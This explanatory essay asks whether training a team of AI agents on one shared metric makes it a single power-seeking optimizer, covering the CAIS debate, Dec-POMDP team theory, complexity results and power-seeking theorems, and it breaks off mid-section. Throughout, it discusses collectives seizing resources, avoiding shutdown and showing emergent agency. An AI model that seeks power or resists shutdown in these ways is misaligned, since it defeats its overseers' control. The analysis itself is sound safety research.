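# Does training or searching over a team of AI agents on one metric make the team a single optimizer?

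## What the claim says and where it came from

A team of AI agents is a set of programs, usually copies of a language model, that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages. Developers can train the members together on a single score for the team's result. Or they can leave the models unchanged ("frozen"), run an automated search over workflows, and keep the one that scores best. A workflow is the set of prompts, roles, tools and message paths that connects the model calls. The claim examined here is that either method makes the whole team a single optimizer. If so, mathematical results about optimal agents seeking power would apply to the team, even if every member does only a narrow job.

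*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work as a small company. A CEO agent hires up to eight specialists, who talk over a message board and share files. Training uses one collective score for everything the agents write, without estimating what each agent contributed. In their safety statement, the developers warn that a collective's performance grows with its size, which may create an incentive to seize resources in more capable systems. They add that long-horizon objectives could favour collectives that are hard to shut down.

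### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot that sees the aisle ahead and moves. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, from what it has observed, such as "if the aisle is blocked, turn left nine times in ten." A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, such as one point per delivered box. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the reward, as when a robot tries both aisles and comes to favour the quicker one.

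The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward. The past matters only through the present state. The warehouse fits the model if the current positions of the robot and the boxes, and the robot's action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for a little less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

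A team of agents also has a *joint policy*, which is the policies of all its members taken together as one rule that maps everyone's observations to everyone's actions. For example, "one robot takes the north aisle whenever the other takes the south" describes the joint policy of two robots, not the policy of either robot alone. A *team reward* is a single score used to train every member.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, help achieve many different final goals. For example, a robot that delivers boxes and one that sweeps floors both do better with a charged battery.

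### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Joint training or workflow search selects one joint policy by one metric.
2. The selected joint policy is near-optimal for that metric.
3. Optimal policies tend to seek power.
4. So the team seeks power, though no member does.

Step 1 is false if no single process selects the behaviour of the whole team. Some developers train only the planning agent and freeze its helpers. Zarov and colleagues report that the Kimi team did this with its K2.5 model, citing instability and the difficulty of telling which agent had earned the reward. Training on the metric still shapes the team's behaviour, but only within the limits of what the fixed helpers can do. Step 1 is also doubtful if the "one metric" combines several. Avalon-M1 learned in 147 environments with different reward scales, so its training optimized a mixture of scores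 weighted partly by how often each environment came up.

Step 2 is false if training stops well short of the best joint policy, and so far it seems to. Avalon-M1's teams averaged 46.3% on 16 held-out benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 51.8% after 200 training steps. *TeamGym* (2026), a test environment for teams whose members hold different pieces of information, includes a run with one policy for a coordinator and another for the participants it questions. Both policies received the same team payoff, and the score rose from 11.97% to 22.38% over 5,120 episodes. Neither system appears close to its best possible performance, although held-out benchmarks are only indirect evidence, since step 2 concerns the metric used in training. The objection may not last, because Avalon-M1's developers had several orders of magnitude less compute for reinforcement learning than frontier training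 runs use. Still, a theorem about optimal policies does not automatically apply to a policy that has only improved.

Step 3 relies on instrumental convergence and on a family of theorems, most of which build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If the theorems' assumptions do not fit the team, the step is false, or at least unproven. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first, because agents can have several goals at once. For example, Thorstad has no plans to rob a bank, even though money would help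 with many of Thorstad's projects.

That objection is much weaker against a policy that is optimal for one score, because nothing restrains such a policy except what the score includes. The objection therefore matters most where step 2 fails. Thorstad's other point, about degree, holds either way. Keeping a battery charged and disempowering humanity both count as "seeking power", but showing that an agent will do the first isn't enough to show that it will do the second.

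Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney tries to state precisely the "important kernel of truth" in it, but finds the theorems limited because they assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, or one trained with that aim. Tarsney also notes that in many situations no option gives clearly more power than another, and in those cases the thesis can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

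Step 4 can fail even if the first three hold. If the best joint policy acquires more computing power, some member has to request it, and one could fairly say that this member seeks power after all. The conclusion is most interesting when the team acquires computing power through many small actions, each innocent in its own context. The conclusion also requires that the team keep pursuing the metric outside training, and a training process that selects for a high score need not produce a system that aims for one.

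### The debate over Comprehensive AI Services

The idea goes back at least to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It proposed that highly capable AI would arrive as "Comprehensive AI Services" (CAIS). Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a text, and together the services could do anything a general intelligence could, including building new services.

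Drexler argued against a common assumption in AI safety, that a system of rational agents amounts to a single agent, and called the case for it "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to combine different agents' utilities (the numerical values they place on outcomes). Game theory shows that rational agents can end up with one result when another would have been better for all of them. Services can compete for a task or criticize one another's proposals. A user can also choose which of two competing services to consult, a choice that wouldn't exist if the services counted as one entity.

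Much of Drexler's case depends on the agents having different aims. If every agent trains on the same reward, there are no rival utilities to combine, and a critic that shares the reward of the agent it reviews is a weak adversary. The single-optimizer claim relies on this gap in his case.

Another of Drexler's arguments bears on step 3 and does not depend on conflict. He argues that instrumental subgoals are useful only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system that has finished translating a sentence gains nothing from owning more computers. Stronger optimization should then make a system narrower, just as a car built for racing cannot carry a busload of passengers. If this is right, searching harder on a bounded metric makes a team safer, roughly the reverse of what the four steps predict. But the objective must be bounded and must penalize resource use and side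 effects. Drexler's own example of the danger is a reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, soon responded on the forum LessWrong with a widely read summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019). He agreed that modular services would come first but expected integrated systems to overtake them, because end-to-end training had beaten hand-structured designs in computer vision and language processing. End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together to improve the final output.

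In the comments, Wei Dai asked why someone could not build a general agent by connecting a planning service to an executing service and to the internet. Shah's answer contains the worry behind step 1. On one conception of the risk, the trouble comes from optimization pressure on the system as a whole, which leaves it "pointed at" a particular goal and using all its intelligence to reach it. Shah said Dai's system is different because it has had no end-to-end training and its aim depends on what someone asks the planner to do. So connecting services does not make one goal-directed agent in this sense, but training the connected system as a whole might. Integrated systems could plausibly keep specializing in bounded tasks and never search broadly for long-term plans, though Shah still worried about trained systems that carry out an optimization of their own.

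Drexler replied in an email, which Shah excerpted with permission, that a broad set of tasks does not form one end-to-end chain. He argued that end-to-end training looked so general only because the systems of the time were narrow. A broad system, in his view, would be a network "more wide than deep", with many separate routes from input to result. The report gives the example of a system that both converses wittily and drives a car, where it is hard to say what single objective would train both skills well. Shah held that the integrated system would perform better on any *particular* task, given enough compute, data and model size, but granted that a structured one would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

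Avalon-M1 partly supports each of their views. It uses one set of weights for every role in 147 environments, which is closer to what Shah expected. But each episode has its own task and score, so many end-to-end relationships pass through the same network, and it is not obvious that they add up to one goal.

A commenter with the username jvmncs then extended the idea. Suppose one language service feeds a text classifier, a keyboard auto-corrector and a translator, and each sends its errors back so that the service can improve. One could then describe the network as a *stochastic computation graph*, a diagram of calculation steps, some of them random, through which a training signal can travel backwards. The commenter conjectured that a service network of this form, after end-to-end training, is equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent.

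This is probably the most explicit early version of the claim, but it is weaker than it sounds. The comment offers no proof, and its author doubted that real service networks would fit the description, particularly where services create new services. The phrase "some utility-maximizing agent" also covers too much. As Drexler had pointed out, an agent that does nothing satisfies the conditions for maximizing a utility function, and so does one that acts only once. To support step 3, one would have to show that the trained network maximizes a function that favours gathering resources. Shah broadly agreed that systems range from modular to end-to-end, and thought the main issue was opacity, because the services would come to share representations that humans find harder to read.

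### Collectives and emergent agency

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected to the notion of a service itself in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that the model needs each service to perform a specific, known task. Otherwise each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways. Ngo also expected companies to remove humans from the links between services to gain efficiency, until the whole system ran under an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". This could produce a single goal-directed system without any joint training, and Drexler agreed that it would be dangerous.

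The following year, *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) distinguished three possibilities that the earlier debate had tended to conflate: a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) made of modules trained end to end, a CAIS-style system of services, and a "collective AGI" of many individually capable AIs that cooperate much as people do. In a collective, training acts on the policies of individual members, and cooperation emerges because it suits their incentives. Ngo expected such a group to be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence, since its members may have conflicting goals. Ngo held this view tentatively, noting that competition among members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

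Teams like Avalon-M1 do not fit fully into any of these categories. Their members are alike and flexible, like those of Ngo's collective, but they train on one score, like Ngo's modules. Ngo expected weaker goal-direction because the members' goals would differ, and a shared reward is meant to remove that difference. The 2020 prediction therefore gives little reason to think jointly trained teams are safe, although it does not show that they are dangerous.

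Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, discuss the possibility under the more general name *emergent agency*. They define emergent behaviours as those that a complex entity exhibits but none of its interacting parts exhibits alone. Emergent agency occurs when a higher-level agent emerges, with capabilities or goals that belong to the collective. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they ascribe goals only where doing so helps to predict behaviour. In their model case, a termite colony, a single termite may be unable to build a mound, and it may be unreasonable to say it has that goal, but the goal predicts the colony's behaviour very well. They also imagine a group of moderation bots that gradually shifts the political views of a social network's users, although each bot only filters content or tries to raise engagement.

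Hammond and colleagues also suggest that power-seeking could be useful to a collective even when it doesn't help the individual members. The four-step argument reaches the same conclusion, but it assumes a shared reward and an optimal policy, and their definition requires neither. They call the discussion speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents such as those built on language models.

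## How a team with one reward becomes one decision problem

The first step of the argument is that if every member of a group wants the same outcome, choosing how all of them should behave is a single optimization problem, however many members there are. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner built a *theory of teams* on this idea before AI teams existed. They defined a team as a set of decision makers who share a goal but hold different information.

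Pynadath and Tambe (2011) adopted this definition for artificial agents in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which first appeared in 2002. All members of a team have exactly the same preferences, and none has private goals. Pynadath and Tambe grant that this may look "bare-bones", since it leaves out joint commitments and mutual beliefs, which other theories of teamwork treat as essential. They regard these as ways a team might score better, not as part of what makes it a team.

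### The model

The standard model of such a team is the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It extends the Markov decision process by letting several agents act at once, without assuming that any of them sees the true state. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a tuple (an ordered list) of nine items, (I, S, A, Z, p, o, r, b₀, T). The paper illustrates the model with a toy problem in which two agents stand in front of two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. The agents can listen for the tiger, but they can't tell each other what they hear.

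| Item | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| I | The agents | Two agents |
| S | The possible states of the world | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| A | The joint actions, each a list of one action per agent | Each agent listens, opens left or opens right, which makes nine combinations |
| Z | The joint observations, one per agent | Each agent hears the tiger on the left or on the right, which makes four combinations |
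| p | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | The tiger stays put while both listen; if anyone opens a door, it moves to a random one |
| o | The probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the new state | If both listen, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85; otherwise the sounds are random |
| r | The team reward for each state and joint action | +20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and so on |
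| b₀ | The starting probability of each state | One half each |
| T | The number of steps | For example, two |

An agent's policy in this model takes in the agent's whole history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and returns its next action. This restricts the joint policy, because each agent's action can depend only on that agent's own history. The value of a joint policy π is the total team reward it can expect over the T steps,

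V(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … ],

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the joint action, and E stands for the average over everything random.

Because there is only one reward, every joint policy gets a single score, so all joint policies can be ranked from worst to best. At least one must be best, because there are finitely many deterministic joint policies and randomizing never beats the best of them. With separate rewards, "best" would be undefined until someone decided how to weigh one agent's reward against another's, which was Drexler's difficulty about combining utilities.

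The Dec-POMDP model also roughly fits teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) uses it to describe a team made up of a planner, writer, reviewer, coder and tester. The agents all see the task brief and the accepted text, but each keeps private notes. Their joint reward combines quality, speed, a penalty for redundant talk, and compliance with rules. However, coordination gets more weight early in training and quality gets more weight later. Because the reward r changes during training, the team strictly speaking faces a series of decision problems instead of one.

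### From many agents to one planner

How closely the team's problem resembles a single agent's depends on what the members know about each other's observations. In the easiest case, every agent sees the full state. Craig Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) treats this case as a "multiagent Markov decision process", a cooperative game whose players share one utility function. One can then replace the team with an imaginary single agent whose action is the list of everyone's actions, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) treats the whole system the same way.

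The imaginary agent has many actions to choose from. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, or nearly ten million. The robots also still have to coordinate. Suppose two robots meet in an aisle, where it is equally good for both to keep left or both to keep right. Both plans are optimal, but if each robot picks one on its own, they may collide. Boutilier discusses imposed conventions and learning as ways to settle such ties.

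Even when no agent sees the full state, communication can turn the team's problem into that of a single agent. Pynadath and Tambe proved that a team with free communication faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the model for a single agent that gets only clues about the state. They assume that sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, that messages arrive instantly and without errors and can carry an agent's entire observation, and that agents forget nothing and all know the same model of the world.

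The proof first shows that, under these conditions, a team can do no better than to have every member share all its observations. If members who withhold information or even lie reported everything they observed instead, each member could work out what it would have believed under the old arrangement and act the same way, so the team could always score at least as well. Once every member knows every observation, the team has one combined history and one combined action, as a single agent does.

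Real teams fall short of this. Messages between language models use tokens, time and limited context, and Qiu and colleagues penalize long or redundant ones. More often, agents share some information and keep the rest to themselves, as Avalon-M1's specialists can with their message board.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed that a team whose agents share only some of their information can be treated as a single agent's problem too. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the *common information*, meaning what every agent knows. Because the coordinator doesn't know what each agent has privately observed, it gives each one a rule, called a *prescription*, instead of a specific action. An example is "if you heard the tiger on the left, open the right-hand door; otherwise listen." The agent then applies the rule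 to its private information.

In their simplest example, two agents both see one common bit (a 0 or a 1). Each also sees a private bit and must choose between two actions. A strategy gives an action for each of the four combinations of bits an agent might see, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 256. The coordinator reads the common bit first. For each value of that bit, an agent has only four rules for choosing an action based on its private bit, so the pair has 16 combinations. Checking 16 combinations for each of the two values takes 32 evaluations instead of 256 and finds an equally good strategy.

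In problems that last many steps, the common information builds up in a shared memory. The model covers agents who see each other's observations after a delay, agents who pool them at fixed intervals, and agents who share only their actions. From the shared memory, the coordinator calculates the probability of each combination of world state and private information, then uses these probabilities to choose the next prescriptions. Nayyar and colleagues proved that the coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP, with prescriptions in place of actions. Any strategy for the coordinator can be converted into one for the separate agents with the same expected reward, and vice versa. The coordinator doesn't have to be a separate program, because its inputs are common knowledge and every agent can run the same calculation to get the same prescriptions.

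If the agents share nothing while they act, a planner can still choose all their rules beforehand. Dibangoye and colleagues formalize this with the *occupancy state*, which gives the probability of every combination of world state and agents' histories, given the rules chosen so far. In the tiger problem, suppose one agent listens on the first step while the other opens a door. The tiger then moves at random and the sounds carry no information. The tiger could be in two places and the agents could have heard four pairs of sounds, so the occupancy state gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8.

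The planner solves a new problem in which each state is an occupancy state and each action is a set of rules, one per agent. The current occupancy state and the chosen rules fully determine the next occupancy state, so the new problem involves no chance. Dibangoye and colleagues proved that an optimal plan for this problem is also optimal for the original team. The planner can even choose the rules one agent at a time without losing optimality, according to *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024).

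But this planner is used at the design stage. In general, the agents cannot access the occupancy state while they act, as *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) stresses for a related class of games. Once the agents start work, each follows its own rule based on its own observations, and no part of the running system has to do what the planner did.

### A game that a team cannot always win

A small game shows how much the missing information can matter. Two agents each see a private bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then choose 0 or 1 without communicating. When both bits are 1, the team wins if the choices differ; otherwise, it wins if they match. Physicists call this the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who devised the experiment behind it. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni, 2026) restates it as a team problem in Marschak and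 Radner's sense.

A central controller that sees both bits wins every time. It chooses 0 for both agents unless both bits are 1, in which case it chooses 0 for one and 1 for the other. The agents could also win every time with a single message, if the first always chose 0 and sent its bit to the second, which chose 1 only if both bits were 1.

Without a message, the best possible result is 3/4. Call the first agent's choices a₀ and a₁, for when it sees 0 and when it sees 1, and call the second agent's choices b₀ and b₁. To win every time, the team would need four things:

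- a₀ = b₀
- a₀ = b₁
- a₁ = b₀
- a₁ ≠ b₁

The first three conditions require all four choices to be equal, which contradicts the fourth. Any pair of rules therefore fails for at least one of the four equally likely pairs of bits. If both agents always choose 0, they fail only when both bits are 1, so they win three times in four.

Random choices don't help, even if both agents can see the same coin flip. A randomized strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its score is an average of their scores and can't exceed the best of them. *Nonlinear Bell inequality for macroscopic measurements* (2019) includes a proof along these lines. Agents who measure entangled particles can beat this limit and win about 85% of the time, as Richard Cleve and colleagues explain in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, but ordinary software agents have no entangled particles to measure.

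The controller can use any of the 4⁴ = 256 rules that map pairs of bits to pairs of choices, and 16 of these always win. The separate agents have only four rules each, so together they can carry out just 16 of the 256, and none of those 16 combinations always wins. Both versions of the game have the same reward and define the best joint policy in the same way, but the team has to search a much smaller set.

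The best policy in that smaller set can also be very simple. An agent that follows "always choose 0" ignores its observation. Someone watching either agent would see no sign of a goal, even though the team is playing optimally. So an optimal joint policy does not guarantee that the members reason about the team's goal, or that they respond to anything.

Optimal teams sometimes need nontrivial rules. Suppose the agents play two copies of the game at once, and the team succeeds only if it wins both. Always choosing 0 succeeds for 9 of the 16 possible combinations of bits. The agents can reach 10 if each lets its bit from one game affect its answer in the other, even though the games are unrelated. Each agent answers 0 in both games unless both of its own bits are 1. In that case, the first agent answers 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, while the second agent answers 0 in the first game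 and 1 in the second.

Linking the copies still helps as their number grows. Always choosing 0 wins all n copies with probability (3/4)ⁿ, while linked strategies can approach a rate of about 0.809 per copy. *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) proves that no strategy without entanglement can beat this rate. If a metric requires success on every task in a bundle, the optimal policies may connect tasks that a designer thought of as separate.

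### When no member can improve alone

A natural way to look for a good joint policy is to start with a guess, change one agent's policy to the best response to the others, and repeat for each agent in turn. Nayyar and colleagues describe this procedure, which stops when no agent can raise the team's score by changing its own policy alone. The resulting joint policy is called *person-by-person optimal*, and in game theory it is a Nash equilibrium. Every joint optimum has this property, but so do some joint policies that are not optimal.

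The reward figures in the tiger problem provide an example. Consider the last step, and suppose both agents know that the treasure is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.85. They have three main options:

- Both listen. The reward is −2.
- One opens the right-hand door while the other listens. The reward is +9 if the door hides the treasure and −101 if it hides the tiger, for an average of −7.5.
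- Both open the right-hand door. The reward is +20 or −50, for an average of +9.5.

If both agents plan to listen, neither can do better by changing its plan alone. Opening the right-hand door would lower the expected reward from −2 to −7.5, and opening the left-hand door would lower it further. The team stays at −2, although the agents could expect +9.5 by changing their plans together.

Each agent in this example fully shares the team's goal and responds perfectly to its partner. The failure comes only from changing one policy at a time. A planner that compares whole joint policies would find the better option, but a learning process that adjusts each member separately might not. So showing that no member can improve the score alone does not show that the team is near-optimal, as step 2 requires.

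### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Even a team that reaches its joint optimum may not behave as a single agent would. The classic demonstration comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems towards a target. Radner had found that a team's best rules are linear (a fixed multiple of what each member observes) if the cost is quadratic, the randomness is Gaussian (bell-shaped), and no member's action affects what another sees. Engineers knew that linear rules, possibly with a constant added, were also optimal for a single controller with perfect memory. Some conjectured that linear rules were optimal in general.

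*A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) refuted the conjecture with a two-step problem. The first agent sees a random number x with standard deviation σ and may shift it to x₁, for a penalty of k²(x − x₁)². The second agent sees x₁ plus random noise of standard deviation 1 and must guess x₁. Its guess u incurs a penalty of (x₁ − u)². The team's goal is to minimize the expected sum of the two penalties.

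A single controller with perfect memory could achieve a total cost of zero by leaving x where it was, remembering it and reporting it exactly. The problem is harder for separate agents because the second never sees x. When k is small and σ = 1/k, the best pair of linear rules has a total cost of nearly 1, while Witsenhausen's alternative has a total cost of only about 0.404. In his alternative, the first agent moves every positive number to +σ and every negative number to −σ. These values are so far apart compared with the noise that the second agent can almost always tell them apart.

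In effect, the first agent uses its action to send a message. Judged alone, that agent might look wasteful, because it takes a penalty for moving a number it could have left in place, but the move makes its partner's job easier. An action therefore carries a direct penalty and also determines how informative a teammate's observation will be, which Baruah and colleagues call the *dual effect*. When both effects matter, an action that is good for one may be bad for the other.

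Witsenhausen noted that even this solution was far from the best, that the problem seemed to have many points where a gradual search could get stuck, and that nobody knew the optimum. Baruah and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2026. But Bansal and Basar, in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, found that linear rules are optimal in a family of similar problems when the cost contains no product of the two agents' decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product because the second agent's guess has to match a number the first agent chose.

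The counterexample gives the single-optimizer claim some support, because it shows that agents with a shared objective can coordinate through their actions alone, without a channel for messages. But it also shows that a result about one agent may not hold for a team. The theorem that linear rules are optimal was correct for a single controller with perfect memory, but it failed when two agents with different information replaced that controller. Theorems about power-seeking therefore need to be checked for agents with different information before anyone applies them to a joint policy.

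### How hard the problem is

Finding the best joint policy can be extremely difficult, again because the agents' information is separate. In the tiger problem with two steps, an agent needs a first action and one for each sound it might hear, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 deterministic policies. The pair has 27² = 729 joint policies. With three steps the pair has about 4.8 million, and with four it has about 200 trillion.

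Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; work first presented in 2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. Deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. The problem is therefore among the hardest of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, the usual standard of efficiency, and the worst cases probably require doubly exponential time.

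Their proof turns a puzzle about filling a huge square grid with tiles, so that neighbouring tiles always match, into a team problem. Each of two agents privately sees one position on the grid and names a tile for it. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be identical, and if they are adjacent, the tiles must match. The team scores 0 if its answers pass these checks and −1 if they don't. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can guarantee a score of 0 only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. A short description can specify an enormous grid, so a small team problem can encode a very large puzzle.

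Together with Pynadath and Tambe's results, this gives a rough scale of difficulty:

| What the agents know | Equivalent problem for one agent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees the full state | Markov decision process | P-complete (solvable in polynomial time) |
| Communication is free, and the combined observations reveal the state | Markov decision process | P-complete |
| Communication is free, but part of the state stays hidden | POMDP | PSPACE-complete (probably not solvable in polynomial time) |
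| Agents cannot communicate, and part of the state stays hidden | A planner choosing everyone's rules in advance | NEXP-complete |

The results in the first two rows are less encouraging than they look because they measure difficulty against the size of the problem's description. That description lists every joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

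These results also concern worst cases and exact solutions. Some team problems are much easier. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) points out that the difficulty falls from NEXP to NP if no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, and if the agents' combined observations reveal the state. A hard worst case doesn't rule out trained teams finding excellent solutions to practical tasks, and a single agent's POMDP is difficult too. But the results show that a shared reward provides no general, efficient way to find the best joint policy, so step 2 needs its own evidence.

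A shared reward does provide one objective, one ranking of joint policies and, in principle, one planner's problem. In this sense, "one optimizer" describes the problem the team faces. It does not yet describe any trained team, because the Dec-POMDP specifies neither a training process nor how well the agents must play. Two agents who open doors at random also have a joint policy and a team reward, and they face the same decision problem as a team that plays perfectly.

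## What the power-seeking theorems say about a joint policy

A shared reward gives a team a best joint policy, but knowing that such a policy exists is not enough to know what it does. Step 3 of the argument addresses this with theorems about what optimal policies have in common across many different rewards. The original theorems concern a single agent that sees the whole state of a finite world.

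### POWER and permuted rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. (The final version appeared in 2021, the date that later work usually gives.) A goal in their model is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. They measure the power that a state s offers by

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

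R is a random reward function, and E averages over reward functions. V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can earn under R starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, since the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to a neighboring state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. But how states rank by POWER depends on which reward functions are possible. If the only possible one gives reward only in the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER.

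Turner and colleagues get around this by *permuting* rewards, or swapping which states receive which rewards. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and the set of all six is the *orbit* of the reward function. Dying is the best outcome in two of them, and staying alive is best in the other four. When Turner and colleagues write that one action is optimal over another for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. A tie therefore counts as "most", and every permutation counts equally, however odd the goal it describes.

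One of Turner and colleagues' results holds at any discount rate. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures open to it after another, and the agent can reach the states involved only through these two actions. Then the action that keeps more futures open is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetry. Their main theorem needs less symmetry, but it covers only agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, so nothing that happens along the way matters to them. If such an agent could settle in any of several states, it is unlikely to settle in any particular one. An agent that enters a shutdown state can never settle anywhere else, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

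Even within this model, optimal actions do not always lead to more POWER. An appendix describes a small environment where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The action that leads to less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, because the higher-POWER state is a detour on the way to most goals.

### From optimal policies to retargetable training

A trained team is unlikely to be exactly optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition. The condition applies to any procedure that takes a target, such as a reward function, and chooses among outcomes. The outcomes are divided into a small set, such as dying, and a larger one, such as eating the cherry or the apple. The procedure is *retargetable* from the small set to the larger one if some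 permutation converts every target that leads to the small set into one that leads to the larger set.

Often several permutations can turn a target that leads to the small set into one that leads to the large set. In Pac-Man, one can swap the reward for dying with the reward for either the cherry or the apple. If n such permutations never produce the same target twice, each target that leads to the small set has n partners that lead to the large one, so at least n/(n + 1) of the targets in every orbit favour the large set or are indifferent. For Pac-Man, n is 2, so the lower bound is 2/3.

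Many procedures meet the condition, including picking the outcome with the highest reward, accepting any outcome above a threshold, and drawing k outcomes at random and keeping the best. Picking the outcome with the *lowest* reward also qualifies, since a Pac-Man player that minimizes reward still survives under four of the six permutations. Much of the result therefore comes from the number of outcomes in each set rather than from how intelligently the procedure chooses between them. But a procedure that always picks death, whatever the target, is not retargetable.

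Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. They illustrate the difference with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so changing the reward can't retarget it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, a later method, can probably be retargeted because it finds its way around the temple. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

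### Two agents and a hub

For example, suppose a team has two agents, and each chooses between pressing a button and waiting. If both press, the team reaches a hub, where the second agent picks one of three final outcomes, A, B or C. Any other pair of choices leads to a fourth outcome, D. The rewards for the four outcomes are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Reaching the hub itself gives no reward, and delay doesn't reduce a reward.

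Going to the hub is optimal unless D has the highest reward. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have it, so the hub is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. Counting permutations gives the same answer, because any four different rewards have 24 arrangements, and 18 of them give the highest reward to A, B or C. Retargetability also gives 3/4, with n = 3, because one can swap D's reward with that of any of the three outcomes at the hub.

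If B is best, the first agent's whole rule is "press", and the second agent's is "press, then pick B". Neither rule refers to rewards, options or the other agent. The agents can only open the hub together, because the team gets D if either one waits. So a team can follow a joint policy that keeps its options open even though no member represents that aim. This is the strongest point in favour of the single-optimizer claim, and it supports Hammond and colleagues' suggestion that power might be useful to a collective without being useful to its members.

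"Power" in this example only means access to three outcomes instead of one, and nothing in the mathematics makes those outcomes dangerous. The 3/4 applies to a process that selects joint policies by their outcomes, not to agents that act at random. Three of the four pairs of choices lead to D, so two agents that press at random would reach the hub only a quarter of the time, and ten agents that all had to press would reach it about once in a thousand attempts. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar distinction between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

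### Which outcomes separate agents can reach

If every member sees the full state, the team faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to its joint policy unchanged, provided their other assumptions hold. Applying the theorems is harder when members see different things.

Using the planner's version of the problem, in which each state is an occupancy state (a set of probabilities over world states and histories), does not avoid the difficulty. That version is fully observed, but one cannot permute its rewards freely. If an occupancy state puts a probability of 1/2 on each of two world states, its reward has to be the average of theirs. A permutation could give it a reward of 10 while both world states kept a reward of 0, which no team reward can produce.

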